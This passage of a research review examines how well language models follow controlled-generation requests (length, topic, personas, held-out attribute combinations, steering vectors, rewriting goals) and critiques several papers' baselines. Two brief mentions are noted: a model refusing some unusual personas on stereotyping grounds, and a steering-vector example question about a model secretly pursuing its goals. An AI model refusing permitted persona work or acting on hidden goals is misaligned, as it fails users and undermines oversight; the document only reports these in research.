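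*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares automatic and human grading. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, an automatic grader found that YandexGPT reached the requested level in 87.15 percent of cases. Manual assessment found that 75 percent of the outputs matched the level in grammar. A1, the simplest of the three levels tested, was the hardest to produce. Results for languages other than English are still scarce, and *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026), a study of Arabic, criticises most existing work for covering only English and relying on one measure of readability.

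### Length and topic in prompted models

In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) requested ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words for every task, without regard to any reference. They tested 26 models from early 2025 or before, all of which have since been surpassed. For exact lengths, the score falls faster for texts that are too short than for those that are too long, so a text 20 percent too short scores 37 out of 100 and one 20 percent too long scores 67. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 75.4, and 23 of the 26 scored below 60.

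Scores were much higher when the request was for "at most" a given length, and 19 models scored above 90. Such requests are easy to satisfy by accident. A model that wrote 100 words every time would stay within seven of the ten limits, but would never match an exact target.

Unlike BART with its length code, these models did respond to the requested number, but they missed it by more as the target grew. They also could not accurately count the words they had written. Summarization had the largest drop in score of the four kinds of task. Scores also fell by 13.6 points as inputs grew from 1,000 to 8,000 words. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), by contrast, input length made hardly any difference to Llama 3, though its summaries also missed longer targets by more.

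In *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) compared how well models control a summary's length and its topic, which they define to include a focus on a particular person. They requested lengths outside the usual range for human summaries. In one dataset, summaries labelled "long" averaged 13.9 percent of the source's length, but the researchers asked for 32.5 percent. A model had up to 20 revisions to come within five percentage points of the target. GPT-4o failed 69.84 percent of the length requests and 0.38 percent of the topic requests.

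The topic result is weaker evidence of control than it appears. To pass, a summary only had to be about as close in meaning to the topic as the least related human summary in the training data. The researchers also did not measure how often summaries passed without any request, so coincidence could explain some of GPT-4o's success, just as it helped uncontrolled BART with important entities.

Some of the length failures could be fixed. When GPT-4o missed the requested length on its first attempt, none of its revisions corrected it. Ryu and colleagues then wrote prompts with step-by-step instructions for measuring the attribute, and had the model explain its mistake before trying again. This reduced Llama3-70B's length failures from 49.36 to 0.55 percent, but Phi-3-medium, a smaller model, still failed every length request.

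## New combinations of familiar attributes

A model that can produce each of several attributes may still fail when a request combines them in a way its training data never did. Training data rarely cover every combination, because just four attributes with five values each make 625 combinations. To test for this weakness, researchers leave some combinations out of the training data and request them afterwards.

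### Held-out pairs that still suit the conversation

Zeng and colleagues did this with DailyDialog, leaving out of training six of the 24 pairs of emotion and dialogue act. CTRL here is DialoGPT, a small dialogue model, fine-tuned with control codes. The researchers' own method, DCG (Disentangled Controllable Generation), leaves DialoGPT unchanged and learns vectors to put in front of the conversation. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "no labels" column shows how often the same kind of model matched the requests when it was trained and run without labels.

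| | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Unseen pairs, no labels | Baseline-corrected control, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, emotion | 71.27 | 67.34 | 62.74 | 0.12 |
| CTRL, act | 43.15 | 33.50 | 35.66 | −0.03 |
| DCG, emotion | 71.07 | 70.66 | 57.06 | 0.32 |
| DCG, act | 39.09 | 38.98 | 30.36 | 0.12 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the first two columns, in which CTRL lost about 4 points on emotion and 10 on acts while DCG lost almost nothing. But the last column shows that, on unseen pairs, CTRL followed only about an eighth of the emotion requests and none of the act requests, while DCG followed about a third of the emotion requests and an eighth of the act requests.

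The baseline is high because this test still requests the reference attribute, which suits the conversation even though the pairing is new to the model. If the two models followed the same shares of requests when asked for all six emotions in every context, CTRL would score about 27 percent and DCG about 43 percent. Nobody has run that test on DailyDialog. CTRL lost 34 points when researchers swapped the emotions on DuLemon, so a small drop on new pairs does not guarantee a small drop on unsuitable ones.

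The drop is hard to interpret because the model fine-tuned without labels also did worse on the unseen pairs, although it had no codes to combine. Replies may be less likely to match these six pairs by chance, or training on replies with the other 18 pairs may have made the model less likely to produce these six.

Some of the accuracy may also come from memorised replies. The researchers split the data by label pair, not by conversation, and trained DCG to predict the earlier conversation as well as the reply. A test reply could therefore appear in training as part of the conversation before a later reply. In the breakfast conversation, DCG wrote "Wow! You really went all out with it! Did you make any coffee?", which is the human reply with two words added.

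The accuracy figures for acts depend on a classifier of doubtful reliability. Five people rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 3 for how clearly they expressed the requested act. DCG averaged 2.85 and CTRL 2.05, a much larger difference than the classifier found, and DCG's near-maximum rating is hard to reconcile with 39 percent accuracy.

### A loss that penalises ignoring the labels

The ordinary training loss gives a model little reason to use a label that the context already predicts. DCG adds a second loss that compares the true pair of labels with altered ones:

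loss = −log [ P(r | d, c) / ( P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′) ) ]

Here r is the human reply, d the conversation so far, c the true pair and each c′ a pair with at least one label changed. DCG used eight altered pairs per example. If the labels don't affect the model's predictions, all nine probabilities are equal and the loss is log 9, or 2.20, however well the model predicts the reply. Training can reduce this loss only by making the reply's probability depend on the labels. If the reply is ten times as probable with the true pair as with each altered one, the loss falls to 0.59.

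Without this loss, DCG's emotion accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 70.66 to 60.41 percent, close to the 57.06 percent it reached with no labels. Baseline-corrected emotion control fell from 0.32 to 0.08. Act accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so the loss helped much more with emotion.

Training makes a happy reply less probable when the label is disgust, but it doesn't show the model a disgusted reply to the same conversation, so it doesn't teach everything needed for a swapped request. Some of the altered pairs were also held-out combinations, so training may have included them, though only with replies that didn't match.

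### Harder ways to split the data

Zeng and colleagues always held out the same six pairs in their test. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CompMCTG, a benchmark with three ways to choose which combinations to hold out. It uses four sets of reviews, with between 8 and 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. The task has no conversation that a requested attribute could fit or contradict.

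The Hold-Out split leaves out one combination, and the researchers repeat this until each combination has been left out once. Every combination then counts equally in both the seen and unseen averages, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The Few-Shot split keeps only as many combinations as are needed to include every individual attribute.

The third split, Attribute Compound Divergence (ACD), trains on half of the combinations and tests on the other half, with the two halves chosen to be as different as possible. Suppose each review has a sentiment, a tense and a grammatical number, with two values each. If the four training combinations always pair positive with present and negative with past, a test request for a positive review in the past tense joins two values that never occurred together in training. If the training combinations are instead positive-present-plural, positive-past-singular,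 negative-present-singular and negative-past-plural, every pair of values occurs in training, and only the triples in the test are new.

ACD measures the difference as

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

where p and q are a pair's shares of all the pairs in the training and test combinations, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The first choice gives D = 1/3 and the second gives 0. A search procedure looks for splits with a high D.

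The table shows accuracy on seen and then unseen combinations, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Distribution-Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| PPLM | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |
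| ChatGPT, five examples in the prompt | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

DCG's advantage over CTRL disappeared on the harder splits. Distribution-Lens, which learns the attributes separately and then searches for an internal representation they share, had the best scores on seen combinations but lost about 30 points or more on unseen ones. PPLM, an early method that adjusts the model's activations with a classifier, lost the least because it had hardly any control even on seen combinations.

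Zhong and colleagues argue that random splits, which they attribute to *Seen to Unseen*, badly underestimate the problem. On restaurant reviews with four attributes, CTRL lost almost no accuracy on a random half of the combinations, but fell from 69.2 to 65.3 percent with an ACD split. The criticism applies less well to DailyDialog because, with only two kinds of attribute, every held-out pair is absent from training and ACD has nothing to maximise. The DailyDialog test was easier mainly because it held out only a quarter of the pairs.

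To reduce the drop, Zhong and colleagues simulate unseen combinations during training. Their method, Meta-MCTG, makes a trial update to a copy of the model using one batch of examples. It then measures the copy's loss on a second batch that recombines the attributes of the first, and updates the real model to reduce the losses on both batches. This raised accuracy on unseen combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but half the changes were smaller than 0.6 points and the largest was 3.64. The method can't run on the Few-Shot split, which has too few combinations to recombine.

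*The Illusion of Control* applied newer models to the same restaurant reviews. Its most successful method converts the requested labels into an internal code. On one held-out combination, this method scored 55.2 percent with GPT-2 and 76.1 percent with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 42.5 percent for guessing. A single combination is weak evidence, because classifiers tend to give garbled text some default label, and a broken system can score well if the held-out combination consists of those defaults.

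### Written commands and a single classifier

A language model has to learn what control codes mean, but it has already learned something about words such as "short" and "sports". *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) therefore replaces the codes with commands such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." Zhang, Glass and He varied the wording with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands a starting symbol into many different sentences.

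The researchers gave the commands to two systems. PrefixLM-NL is GPT-2 fine-tuned to continue a command with matching text. FUDGE-NL uses weighted decoding, with a classifier that estimates whether the text so far fits the command. To create new combinations, the researchers took each topic and sentiment in turn, removed every mention of length from its commands, and then requested it with a randomly chosen length. The table gives the percentage of texts with both requested attributes.

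| | All combinations in training | Combination held out |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixLM-NL, news | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| FUDGE-NL, news | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| PrefixLM-NL, reviews | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| FUDGE-NL, reviews | 64.0 | 4.6 |

These requests were not taken from reference texts, so PrefixLM-NL could not have succeeded by reproducing what a person had written. With five sentiments and five lengths, a system that ignored the request would score about 4 percent on reviews. FUDGE-NL scored roughly that, and its news text also became much less fluent.

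This is a failure of one version of FUDGE, not necessarily of weighted decoding. The original FUDGE multiplies the estimates of separate classifiers, so a new combination of topic and length needs no new classifier. FUDGE-NL uses a single classifier for the whole command, which had to score a kind of command missing from its training data. Zhang, Glass and He did not test separate classifiers on the held-out combinations. Zeng and colleagues also gave FUDGE a single classifier for each pair of emotion and act. On unseen pairs, its responses matched the requested act 27.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than those of DialoGPT with no control.

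A new attribute was much harder than a new combination of familiar ones. When the researchers removed a news topic from training altogether, PrefixLM-NL wrote about it in 22 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for the topics it had trained on. Training on other news datasets with different topics raised the rate from 22 to 45 percent.

### Steering several attributes at once

Steering vectors seem well suited to new combinations, because developers can make one vector per attribute and add them together. But the vectors can interfere with each other. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found in *ORBIT* that in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine similarity of −0.45), so adding them partly cancels both. The vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone overlapped (0.46), so adding them makes what they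 share too strong.

ORBIT replaces the sum with a single rotation. At each token, it identifies the requested attributes that the model's internal state points away from and combines their directions into one target. It then rotates the relevant part of the state towards that target without changing its length, and leaves the rest unchanged. An optional extra push strengthens the effect.

Averages can hide a method that improves one attribute at another's expense, so Ghasemi and colleagues score the change Δ in each of the K requested attributes and combine the changes into a geometric gain:

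gain = ± (|Δ₁| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

The sign is positive only if every attribute improved. Changes of +4 and +1 give a gain of 2, while +4 and −1 give −2, although their average is +1.5. Oddly, once any attribute gets worse, a bigger improvement in another lowers the score, so changes of +9 and −1 give −3.

When three personality traits were requested at once on Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT gained 0.99 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.11 for adding vectors. With three conversational tones, ORBIT gained only 0.02. The requested attributes can't all have improved together in every reply, though Ghasemi and colleagues take ORBIT's positive gains as confirmation that they improve together. When two traits were requested, 57 percent of the targeted traits improved on average, so both can have improved in at most 57 percent of replies.

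K-Steering, the method in *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025), uses one classifier for all the attributes and pushes the model's activations in the direction that raises the classifier's scores for the requested ones. On OLMo-2, it raised the average probability of the requested tones by 0.37 when one tone was requested and by 0.09 when three were. Part of that decline occurs because the classifier's probabilities add up to one, so three requested tones can't average more than a third each.

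Both methods learn from single attributes, so every combination is new in one sense. However, the researchers then tune the strength of the intervention for each combination they test, so neither study holds combinations out. *ORBIT* requires this tuning only for the optional push.

Training on the combination itself can make a large difference. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) kept the steering vectors fixed and trained small "gates" that set each vector's strength based on the model's current state. They tested 126 language-behaviour pairs, such as German and humour, on nine models.

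| Method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together on each pair | 82.5 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Vectors added at constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

The best method was trained on examples of every pair it was tested on. For a new pair, a developer would have only the separately trained gates, which scored lower than a prompt. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), adding a language vector to a conciseness vector, with strengths taken from single-attribute tests, also generally did worse than prompting.

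In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) do test combinations that were left out of training. They train one input token for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as replying in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. They then train another token, placed between the others to mean roughly "and", on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. An "unseen" combination includes at least one of the remaining four. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's replies that satisfied every request.

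| Method | Two behaviours, seen | Two, unseen | Three, all familiar | Three, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Both together | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

The third column gives the clearest evidence of generalisation. The "and" token was trained only on pairs of behaviours, yet the steering tokens combined three familiar behaviours about as well as written instructions did.

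The steering tokens scored 14 points lower on unseen pairs than on seen ones, but this drop does not clearly show a penalty for novelty. Written instructions lost 19 points, although the researchers had not trained the model on any of these combinations. They explain that some of the held-out behaviours are harder, such as writing German in title case when German already capitalises its nouns.

The merged adapters are small sets of extra weights trained separately for each behaviour, so they had never trained on the "seen" pairs either. The novelty of the combinations therefore can't explain their 37-point drop, which the researchers take as a failure to generalise. The harder behaviours must have hurt the adapters more than they hurt the other methods, so subtracting the instructions' drop from another method's doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. Holding out each behaviour in turn, as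 CompMCTG does with combinations, would isolate it.

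## Unlikely personas and unusual rewriting goals in prompted models

Models that follow instructions may do worse when a request clashes with the rest of the prompt. Researchers have tested this with personas that hold an unexpected opinion and with rewriting goals that rarely go together, such as making a text harder to read but less formal.

These tests compare expected requests with unexpected ones. They have no reference responses, so they can't measure how much a reference-attribute test inflates a score. But a large gap in scores between expected and unexpected requests would still be a warning about reference-attribute tests, because most of their requests are expected.

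### Opinions that do not fit the group

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave models personas that combined a demographic group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Using data from the American Trends Panel, a US survey panel run by the Pew Research Center, they called a persona incongruous if belonging to the group made the opinion less likely, and congruous if it made the opinion more likely. In that panel, 44.5 percent of self-described liberals and conservatives hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. It is therefore reasonable to ask a model for an incongruous persona, which was less certain for some of the emotions in the dialogue tests.

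The researchers used three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, white and Black people, and men and women. For each pair, they chose 20 opinions on which the two groups differed most and combined each opinion with both groups, so that it was congruous in one persona and incongruous in the other. An opinion that is hard for models to express therefore lowers both the congruous and the incongruous average. In the DuLemon test, many of the unsuitable emotions were also rare, so it lacked this control.

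Liu and colleagues also requested each opinion without naming a group. Seven models wrote 50 statements per prompt, 105,000 in total. GPT-4 labeled each statement as supporting the requested opinion or its opposite, and its labels closely matched those of crowdworkers. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the requested opinion, averaged over the seven models.

| Topic | Opinion alone | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
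|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The gap between congruous and incongruous personas averaged 9.7 points across the topics. The first column helps explain this gap. Adding an expected group made almost no difference, while adding an unexpected one lowered the score on every topic. On politics, the expected group multiplied the odds of success by about 1.1, and the unexpected group divided them by about 3.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the group and write its typical opinion even when the prompt asks for the opposite.

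This differs from the coincidental matches that raise scores in dialogue tests, but a test limited to congruous personas would also miss it. The study has no uncontrolled baseline because the researchers never asked for a group's statements without specifying an opinion. They did ask the models the original survey questions with no persona, but the answers hardly predicted which opinions the models would express on request. Models were easier to steer towards the side they had chosen in the survey only 51.5 percent of the time.

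The seven models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of Llama 2 and four of Tülu 2) date from 2023, so the figures are dated. The drop varied by model and attribute. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100.0 to 83.5 percent on politics but had no gap on gender. Of the Tülu 2 models without preference training, the smaller fell from 90.0 to 63.8 percent on politics and the larger from 86.3 to 75.6 percent. Both Llama 2 models lost about 15 points despite their different sizes.

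Preference training made models easier to steer but made their output less diverse. The cleanest comparison is between versions of Tülu 2 with and without it. Liu and colleagues measured how much the statements for one prompt differed in meaning, counting only those that expressed the requested opinion. Preference training lowered this diversity score from 0.522 to 0.431 in the smaller model and from 0.535 to 0.478 in the larger one. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the easiest model to steer and had by far the lowest diversity, at 0.186. Control scores don't measure this loss of diversity, because fifty near-identical statements count as fifty successes.

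### Personas judged against real people

Newer models can still exaggerate what a group's members have in common. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared answers from Claude and Llama models with those of real respondents to a US survey. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in the respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent. If a model portrays liberals as far more alike than they are, a liberal with an unexpected opinion differs more from the model's typical liberal than from the real average liberal.

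When researchers give a model a real person's profile and compare its answers with that person's, most of the score can come from answers the model would have given without the profile. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a comparison across 164 outcomes in which accuracy was 0.748 with a full persona, 0.746 with only demographic details, 0.734 with an empty persona, and 0.629 with random answers. With the empty persona as the uncontrolled baseline, baseline-corrected control for the full persona is only about 0.05.

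The same concern applies to QuirkyMind, a method designed for incongruous personas. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) tested it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 3). For each respondent in the Pew panel, the model receives a short background, such as political leaning and income, and has to choose the answer the person gave. QuirkyMind also supplies earlier questions and answers. It trains an internal representation of the persona to stay close to the person's actual answers, then trains the model to put that representation into words.

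| Accuracy (%) | Plain prompt, congruous | Plain prompt, incongruous | QuirkyMind, congruous | QuirkyMind, incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 28.6 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 29.3 | 27.8 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 3 | 28.5 | 26.8 | 40.6 | 38.2 |

The gaps between congruous and incongruous personas are under four points, much smaller than the 17 points that Liu and colleagues found on politics. But the two tests measure different abilities. Liu and colleagues stated the unexpected opinion in the prompt, so a model that didn't express it had failed to follow instructions. In the test by Chu and colleagues, the model has to guess the opinion, and with a plain prompt the models guessed so badly that a gap could hardly appear. The paper's example questions have four options, including a refusal to answer, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Chu and colleagues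 also use "incongruous" in a weaker sense, applying it to 61 percent of their data.

The paper's overall result for Llama, a rise from 28.8 to 40.7 percent, doesn't fit the table, because an overall accuracy has to lie between the accuracies of the two groups. Most of the discrepancy comes from politics, where the paper gives Llama 48.4 percent overall but only 17.9 percent for congruous personas and 12.3 percent for incongruous ones.

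The politics scores also suggest that some models gave every respondent the same answer. With a plain prompt, all three models scored exactly 13.8 percent. With one earlier answer added, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5 percent with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is what one run at 13.8 and another at 47.2 would produce. Mistral scored 47.2 percent with the full method. The same two values could recur across models because one option was right for 13.8 percent of respondents and another for 47.2 percent. In that case, Mistral's gain on politics came from switching to a more popular answer, not from portraying individuals better. A baseline that always picks the most common answer would test this, but the paper doesn't report one for these questions.

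### Measuring a persona by what it changes

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, ask a model the same two-option question twice, with prompts that differ in one trait, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. They measure the trait's effect as the change in the log odds of one option over the other, which cancels out any preference the model has regardless of the trait.

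One study measured 57 traits in seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5, before and after the training that teaches models to follow instructions. That training did not strengthen every trait equally. For example, the first stage of OLMo-3's training strengthened the trait's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of trait and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

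Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a relationship measured in one setting holds in another. They described training's effect on each trait with a multiplier, fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and used them to predict answers to 45 new ones. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, separate multipliers for each trait and task predicted significantly better than one multiplier for everything. These separate multipliers seldom carried over to other models. Even when rescaled for the new model, they did worse than a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. When the prompts were reworded, fitting new multipliers worked better than rescaling the old ones in all six pairs tested. A persona's success with one model and wording is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another.

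The researchers also found that a trait placed inside a full personal profile kept only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had on its own. They tested models that had not yet had instruction training, and the length of the profile or the position of the trait could explain some of the drop. They did not sort the profiles by whether the trait suited them, so the drop may have nothing to do with incongruity. It still means that testing one trait at a time reveals little about detailed personas.

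A strong response to a persona can also be wrong. In a separate comparison with US survey data, the models correctly predicted which of two groups would favour an answer more in 57 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95 percent of the time. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas fitted the human answers worse. Adjusting each model's confidence removed almost all of this disadvantage but could not correct the direction of a group difference.

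### Unreflective personas and refusals

The newest models in these studies failed completely at playing unreflective personas. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (November 2026) gave models personas with different levels of reflection, meaning the habit of checking a first intuition, and tested them on questions that people often answer intuitively but wrongly. In four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona answered every question correctly, regardless of its assigned level. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol its persona's level also did not bring back the intuitive errors, with reasoning on or off.

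On this test, a researcher who requested only highly reflective personas would have concluded that control over Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfect. Requesting unreflective ones shows that the instruction had no effect. Personality questionnaires might not expose the problem. *Imperfectly Imperfect* warns that personas can describe their traits coherently while their behaviour fails to vary as people's does. The models may be able to make an unreflective person's errors if the prompt asks for them directly. In Farajidizaji and Raina's test, the largest Qwen3.5 model nearly always chose a wrong answer when told to. An unreflective persona only implies that the model should sometimes be wrong.

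Some models refuse unusual personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping. It also refused some personas that it treated as contradictory. Both a refusal and a stereotyped answer fail the request, but training on more examples of unusual people might fix only the stereotyping.

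### Rewriting goals as points in a space

Personas are hard to score, because success depends on another model's judgement or on survey data. Chang and colleagues, who proposed giving common and rare goals equal weight, instead asked models to rewrite texts and measured the results with fixed formulas. They used four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

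grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formality formula compares parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.

The researchers rescaled each attribute so that 0 to 1 covered the middle 95 percent of a collection of 8,303 news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and television recaps. On the difficulty scale, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space", and a request is a movement from the source text z₀ to a goal z\*. The model's output is a third point, ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between z\* and ẑ, and it has two parts:

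miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / (distance requested)

side effects = (error at right angles to that direction) / (distance moved)

In an invented example, a text has a difficulty of 0.2 (about grade 4.8) and a formality of 0.3. The user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.6 (about grade 8.9) without changing the formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.7.

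| | Difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Goal | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Movement requested | 0.4 | 0 |
| Actual movement | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The output falls 0.1 short on difficulty and overshoots by 0.4 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The output moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This output would pass a test that checked only whether the text had become harder to read.

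The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048 requests. The researchers chose texts that covered the space as evenly as possible. Each goal changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. They kept every goal within the scale, since a very informal text can't become much more informal. The prompts described the changes in words, adding "slightly" for small ones and "much" for large ones. Because these words are inexact, the researchers grouped the changes into matching bands before scoring them.

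### Side effects on ordinary and unusual requests

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that chose a random level for every attribute. Returning each text unchanged would be a harder baseline, with an error of about 0.66 if the texts and goals were spread as intended. That figure is a rough estimate that ignores the bands. By that estimate, the model closed only about a third of the distance to the goal.

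The best median side-effect score of any model on a single attempt was 0.718. This corresponds to a movement at 46 degrees to the requested direction, which goes slightly further sideways than forwards. A movement in a random direction in four dimensions would have a median score of about 0.91, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. Larger models were more accurate in the size of their changes. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion one, but side effects barely improved.

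Texts that are harder to read are often more formal. Chang and colleagues compared requests that follow this link with requests that go against it, which is the closest parallel to swapping attributes. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535, about a third higher, when it moved them in opposite directions. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A benchmark built from common requests would contain more that move both attributes in the same direction, so its measured error would be lower.

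Some of this link may come from English itself. Replacing pronouns with nouns makes a text more formal by this formula, and it also tends to bring in longer words, which raise the reading grade. The models also seem to contribute. In a preliminary analysis of rewrites by the smaller Llama 3.1, the researchers looked at changes that neither the source text nor the instruction explained. Many of the correlations between attributes in these changes had the opposite sign from those in the source texts, so the model had not simply preserved the patterns it was given.

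Chang and colleagues also compared results with and without the even spread of source texts, and found little difference. They drew the goals evenly in both cases, so the comparison does not show whether an even spread of goals matters.

All the models in this study came out before mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released in 2026. The nearest later evidence is *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), which requested one style at a time from eight models in two domains. In one comparison, replies prompted to be friendly were judged more professional than neutral replies only 37.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The 2026 paper counts an unrequested style change as a side effect only if it contradicts what the meanings of the two style words would suggest, so its results are not comparable with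 the side-effect scores above. It also doesn't separate common requests from unusual ones.

### More attempts and further training

Prompting did little to reduce side effects. They stayed high in the smaller Llama 3.1, even though adding specific editing instructions and dropping an instruction to change nothing else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Generating several rewrites and choosing the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, the same model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 on a single attempt. The model could therefore produce suitable rewrites, but did not do so often. Beyond four attempts, doubling the number lowered the error by at most 0.031. Choosing the best rewrite also required the same formulas that graded the results, and a user with a less measurable goal would not have them.

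Chang and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that came close to the goal. The training covered only difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table gives average scores on 64 new texts with 16 goals each.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
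| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Returning a text unchanged gives a miscalibration of exactly 1, so before training the model made almost no net progress towards the goals. It copied the source word for word in 13.2 percent of cases, which explains some of its low side-effect score, because an unchanged text has no side effects. Training ended the copying and made the model much better at changing the requested attribute, but average side effects rose slightly.

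The researchers also tested requests to change both attributes, which the model had not seen in training.

| Average side effects | Both in the same direction | In opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.216 | 0.330 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.238 | 0.341 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.322 | 0.317 |

They interpret the closed gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two attributes more independently. But the gap closed because side effects became worse on the usual requests, while the score for unusual requests hardly changed. A smaller gap between usual and unusual requests therefore does not by itself show that a model has become better at the unusual ones.

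Individual rewrites show some learning. One request was to make a social media post more formal but easier to read. Before training, the model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence beginning "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". Its longer words raised the reading level by about seven grades. The trained model also used longer words, but it offset their effect on the reading level by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words.

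In another case, the trained model had to make a news story less formal without changing its difficulty. It added so many adverbs and interjections that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. The formality score fell as requested, partly because filler words lower the score.

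## Steering vectors outside the setting they were made in

Only a few studies of how steering vectors generalise test attributes that the model would be unlikely to produce unprompted. Most test new prompts or new kinds of text. Steering vectors might be well suited to requests that clash with the context, because they change the model's internal activations and developers usually add the same vector whatever the context, whereas prompts and control codes are part of the model's input and the rest of the input can outweigh them.

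### Making and adding the vector

The most common method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of texts that differ in one attribute. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, took theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by working in secret. One text of the pair ends with the letter for "Yes" and the other with the letter for "No". A program runs both texts through the model, records the activations h at one layer, and averages the differences over n pairs:

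v = (1/n) Σ [h(text with the attribute) − h(text without it)]

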